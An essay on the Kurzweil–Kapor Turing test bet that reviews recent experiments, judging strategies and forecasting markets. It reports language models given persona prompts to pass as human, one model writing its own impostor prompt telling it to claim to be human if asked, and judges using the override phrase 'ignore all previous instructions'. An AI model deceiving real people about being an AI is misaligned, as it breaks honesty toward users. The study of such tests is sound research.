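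Kurzweil's reasoning has still held up better than Kapor's. He said that the successful machines would recognize patterns, organize themselves and run many operations in parallel. Language models broadly fit that description, though they run on digital chips rather than the analog hardware he favored. He was also right to emphasize computing power, though for a reason he did not give. He expected fast hardware to run software that scientists had extracted from the brain, but developers used the hardware to produce the software. Training, in Carlsmith's words, turns computing power and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

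### Whether imitation requires the experience

Kapor's argument about bodies and feelings depends on the claim that a machine without human experiences cannot talk convincingly about them. Kurzweil separated what a conscious being can do, such as reflecting on itself and modeling other people, from whether it experiences anything. A Turing test measures only what the machine can do, and he saw no reason a machine could not build the same kind of models.

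Turing had taken a similar position. In a passage that *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025) reproduces, he accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question. Everyday life also offers some evidence against Kapor. People who were born blind can talk sensibly about colors, and novelists write convincingly about wars they never fought in. Kapor could fairly reply that these people draw on other human experiences, such as fear or cold, and that a computer has none.

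Language models have weakened that reply. Many readers find their writing about grief and toothache natural, though the models have no human body and few researchers believe they feel either. So either good imitation does not require the experience, at least for the length of an ordinary chat, or the models do feel something and Kapor was wrong about what computers could have. He can still argue that a determined judge would eventually tell the model from a person.

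The same evidence also casts doubt on Kurzweil's first premise. If a machine can imitate people by learning how they write, it might pass while still falling short of them in other kinds of thinking. In an email that the AI critic Gary Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil said he still expected AI by 2029 that could perform any cognitive task an educated human can, though matching the best human poets might take longer. The bet requires only that a computer pass under its rules, so Kurzweil would win even if it passed by some trick he had thought impossible.

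## What later Turing tests show about the bet

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It had convinced 33 percent of the judges at a Royal Society event in London that it was human, as *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts. Many people thought the chatbot, which relied almost entirely on tricks, had won Kurzweil the bet. He received congratulations from around the world, but he called them premature and did not claim the money.

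The organizers had treated Turing's forecast that a computer would fool judges 30 percent of the time after five minutes as a pass mark. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) objected that the judges had identified the program correctly almost 70 percent of the time, when a pass should mean they do no better than chance. Kurzweil thought naive judges were easy to fool in five minutes. He also objected that Goostman posed as a 13-year-old whose first language was not English, which gave the judges a reason to excuse ignorance and strange replies.

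Kurzweil tried the program himself. He asked how many marbles would be in a bowl of two if he added two more, and it replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number. It asked three times where he lived, twice after he had answered. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he had predicted premature announcements like this one, and also that machines would actually pass the test some time before most people agreed that they had.

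### Five minutes with a language model

Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego produced much stronger evidence for Kurzweil. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. They later published the work in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adding a replication with longer chats.

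Each judge chatted on a split screen with a human and a machine at the same time, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, took turns as the judge and as the human being judged. They played 1,023 games, with a median of only eight messages per game.

Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. They told the other models only that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human, plus some background about the game and recent news. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

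| System | Persona prompt | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50 percent means the judges did no better than guessing. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never score higher, because nothing can be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen answer that some people seem more human than others in a chat, so a machine can beat most of them. They add that the foils might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old. The dispute does not affect the bet, because a computer that the judges rank above all the foils passes the rank order test.

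Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23 percent of the time, which is a reason for caution about their judgment. Some chose it because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. The students, who could ask each other about campus life, were better than the online workers at identifying every machine, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time.

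### Longer chats and better judges

For the replication, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 online workers and set every game to fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The judges identified GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of its games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent.

The LLaMa results best show the effect of the extra time, because the model, the persona and the source of the judges stayed the same. LLaMa's score among online workers fell from 65 percent to 56 percent, but with about 150 games in each study, the drop could easily be chance. Jones and Bergen also found that judges who exchanged more messages in the fifteen minutes were no more accurate. That is mildly encouraging for Kurzweil, but the judges divided the time between two candidates, so each candidate got about a sixteenth of the time the bet allows.

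These scores come from a choice between two candidates, while the bet's judges rank four. A simple model can estimate the computer's chance of passing the bet's rank order test from its score against a single foil, *p*. Each foil has a weight of 1, and the computer has a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each judge picks first place at random in proportion to the weights, then picks second place the same way from the remaining candidates, and so on. With GPT-5's score of 59 percent, the computer would pass in about 71 percent of trials, compared with 56 percent for a perfect imitation, which would score 50 percent. With GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent, it would pass in about 90 percent of trials, and with that model's score of 36 percent without the persona prompt, in about 33 percent. If two hours with the committee's judges produced results similar to those from fifteen minutes with online workers,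 Kurzweil would be the favorite.

In May 2026 a Finnish experiment used much longer games, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and a human foil in Finnish. They had predicted that the judges would expose the model, partly because developers have far less Finnish than English text to train on. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed.

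The length of the games, however, overstates how much questioning took place. Judges asked a median of only five questions, and each was also answering someone else's. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the foil's answers, which removed a possible clue. With only 36 games, the result is compatible with judges correctly picking the human anywhere from about 35 to 67 percent of the time in the long run.

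Machines have also failed some recent tests, though the models were older. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier experiments with one human and one machine, judges identified the language model more than 90 percent of the time. In a test of GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit, all but one participant identified it correctly.

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports the closest thing to a test with expert judges. Rock climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model was convincing in several areas but fell short on bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen write that it could use the slang and state the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This is the best experimental support for Kapor's argument about bodies, although the study was a pilot and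 the model was released in 2023.

None of these experiments comes close to the bet's combination of long interviews and several foils.

| Test | Length | Judges | Human foils | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | 2 hours with each candidate | 3 per trial, chosen by the committee | 3 per trial | 2 of 3 votes for "human", and a median rank at least equal to those of 2 foils |
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | Up to 5 minutes for both candidates | Students and online workers | 1 per game | Judges no better than chance |
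| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes for both candidates | Online workers | 1 per game | Judges no better than chance |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, median of 5 questions | People from a Finnish university's participant database | 1 per game | Judges no better than chance |

### What a skilled judge could try in two hours

Kapor expected a judge to expose the machine by asking about the most human things, but this has not worked well for ordinary judges. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences, along with questions about the weather, tended to be the least effective. They suggest this is because the models' training data contain so much writing about love or the feel of wind on one's face. The Finnish judges did a little better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, but no better than chance when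 they relied on signs of a body in a physical place. However, they relied on signs of a body only 14 times, which is too few for a fair test.

The judges did worst when they relied on style. In 23 of their assessments, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right only twice. They would have done far better by assuming the opposite, which suggests that they lacked an up-to-date idea of what a model can do. A committee that wanted a hard test could first let its judges practice against current models.

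Jones and Bergen's most successful judges typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or used a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore all previous ones. Weintraub had suggested gibberish to Shieber in 1991. Few judges tried these methods, so those who did may just have been better judges in general.

Two hours would also let a judge check whether a candidate's story is consistent. In the TWiT interview of March 2025, Kurzweil named a consistent personality as something machines could not quite manage yet, though he added, "We're getting there." The experiments so far provide little evidence on this. The Finnish judges based only 9 of their 178 assessments on how an answer fitted with earlier ones, and five questions give a judge few answers to compare. A judge in the bet could ask about a candidate's sister in the first ten minutes and ask about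 her again in a different way an hour later. But human foils forget things too, so a contradiction would not prove that a candidate was a machine. The persona prompt in the Finnish study exploited this by allowing the model to forget details and change its mind.

Judges can also recognize a machine because it performs too well. Kurzweil agreed with his interviewer that a computer that did four days' work in 40 seconds would be obvious, so it "has to dumb itself down". Slowing its replies is easy, and Jones and Bergen delayed every machine's messages according to their length, but choosing what the machine should not know is harder. Jones and Bergen's judges were most often right when they cited how a candidate handled questions or something a candidate did not know, because the candidate who lacked knowledge was usually the person. Over two hours, the machine would need believable gaps in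 its knowledge, such as those of a nurse who knows drug doses but has forgotten most of her school history. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes measuring this problem by checking whether judges identify the AI more often when they also rank its answers as the best.

Small writing habits may be another weakness for machines. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. A person wrote one answer in each pair and a GPT model wrote the other. The more than 3,800 participants found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's. Yet a statistical model that used features such as punctuation, typos and repetition told GPT-5's answers from human ones about 92 percent of the time, down from 98 percent for GPT-4. GPT-5 was also much better than people at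 picking out its own kind of answer.

So the clues were there, but most people missed them. The bet's judges can't use software to find them, but they could learn what to look for. When Zhao and colleagues asked people which answer came from the AI, those who used chatbots most were better at picking out GPT-5's. Jones and Bergen, however, found no such benefit in their chats. A developer could remove some of these clues by having the machine make more typos.

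### Why an honest assistant makes a poor impostor

AI companies generally train their assistants to be honest about what they are. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model without any prompt would fail the test trivially, by admitting to being an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it.

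A persona prompt was enough to overcome the model's training for fifteen minutes. Over two hours, a judge has many more chances to make the model drop the persona, for instance by asking for a tasteless joke or for advice that a cautious company would not want its product to give. A polite refusal in the style of a help desk could identify it as a machine. Human foils might refuse too, but probably in different words.

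Because the models scored poorly without a persona, Bergen said that they can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish study suggests that models are getting better at this. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model in a few sentences and asked it to write a prompt for the impostor. The final prompt included instructions to be brief, hesitate now and then, avoid lists and constant friendly approval, and claim to be human if asked. The researchers added only the instruction about length.

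Whoever enters a machine in the bet could go further and train it to pass as human, which Jones and Bergen think would work in principle. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* would ban such training and require the ordinary public version of an AI. Kurzweil and Kapor made no such rule, so Kurzweil could choose a system trained for the test. He would need a company willing to train a model to deceive people for hours, or a model such as LLaMa, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

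### What Kurzweil and the forecasters expect

In the March 2025 interview, Kurzweil said he had expected about five years in which some people would say machines were passing the test and others would not believe it. He thought this period had begun and that everyone would be convinced by 2029. He also called 2029 one of the more conservative predictions. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news item on itmania.hu, reported in September 2026 that he still stood by his forecast.

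Forecasters have favored Kurzweil, though by very different margins. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, posted the bet as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance as of October 30, 2025. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, his chance was 60 percent in July 2025. By November 24 it was 52 percent, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. These figures are about a year old and predate both the publication of the fifteen-minute replication and the Finnish test.

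Most of the gap probably comes from who was forecasting and how, more than from the wording of the questions. Manifold also had a market with the same title as the Metaculus question, and in November it stood at 55 percent, close to Manifold's other figure. The wording may still explain part of the gap. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* depends on the Long Now Foundation arranging a test and deciding the result, so a trader could be sure that machines will be good enough and still doubt that anyone will organize the test in time.

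Another Metaculus question (Metaculus, 2022) covers a long Turing test with informed judges who are trying to expose the machine. In October 2025, its median forecast for a machine passing was May 10, 2029. That implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of 2029, which is much closer to Manifold's odds on the bet. Different people answered the two Metaculus questions, but the difference is what one would expect if forecasters thought the bet's committee might choose easier judges than Kapor had in mind.
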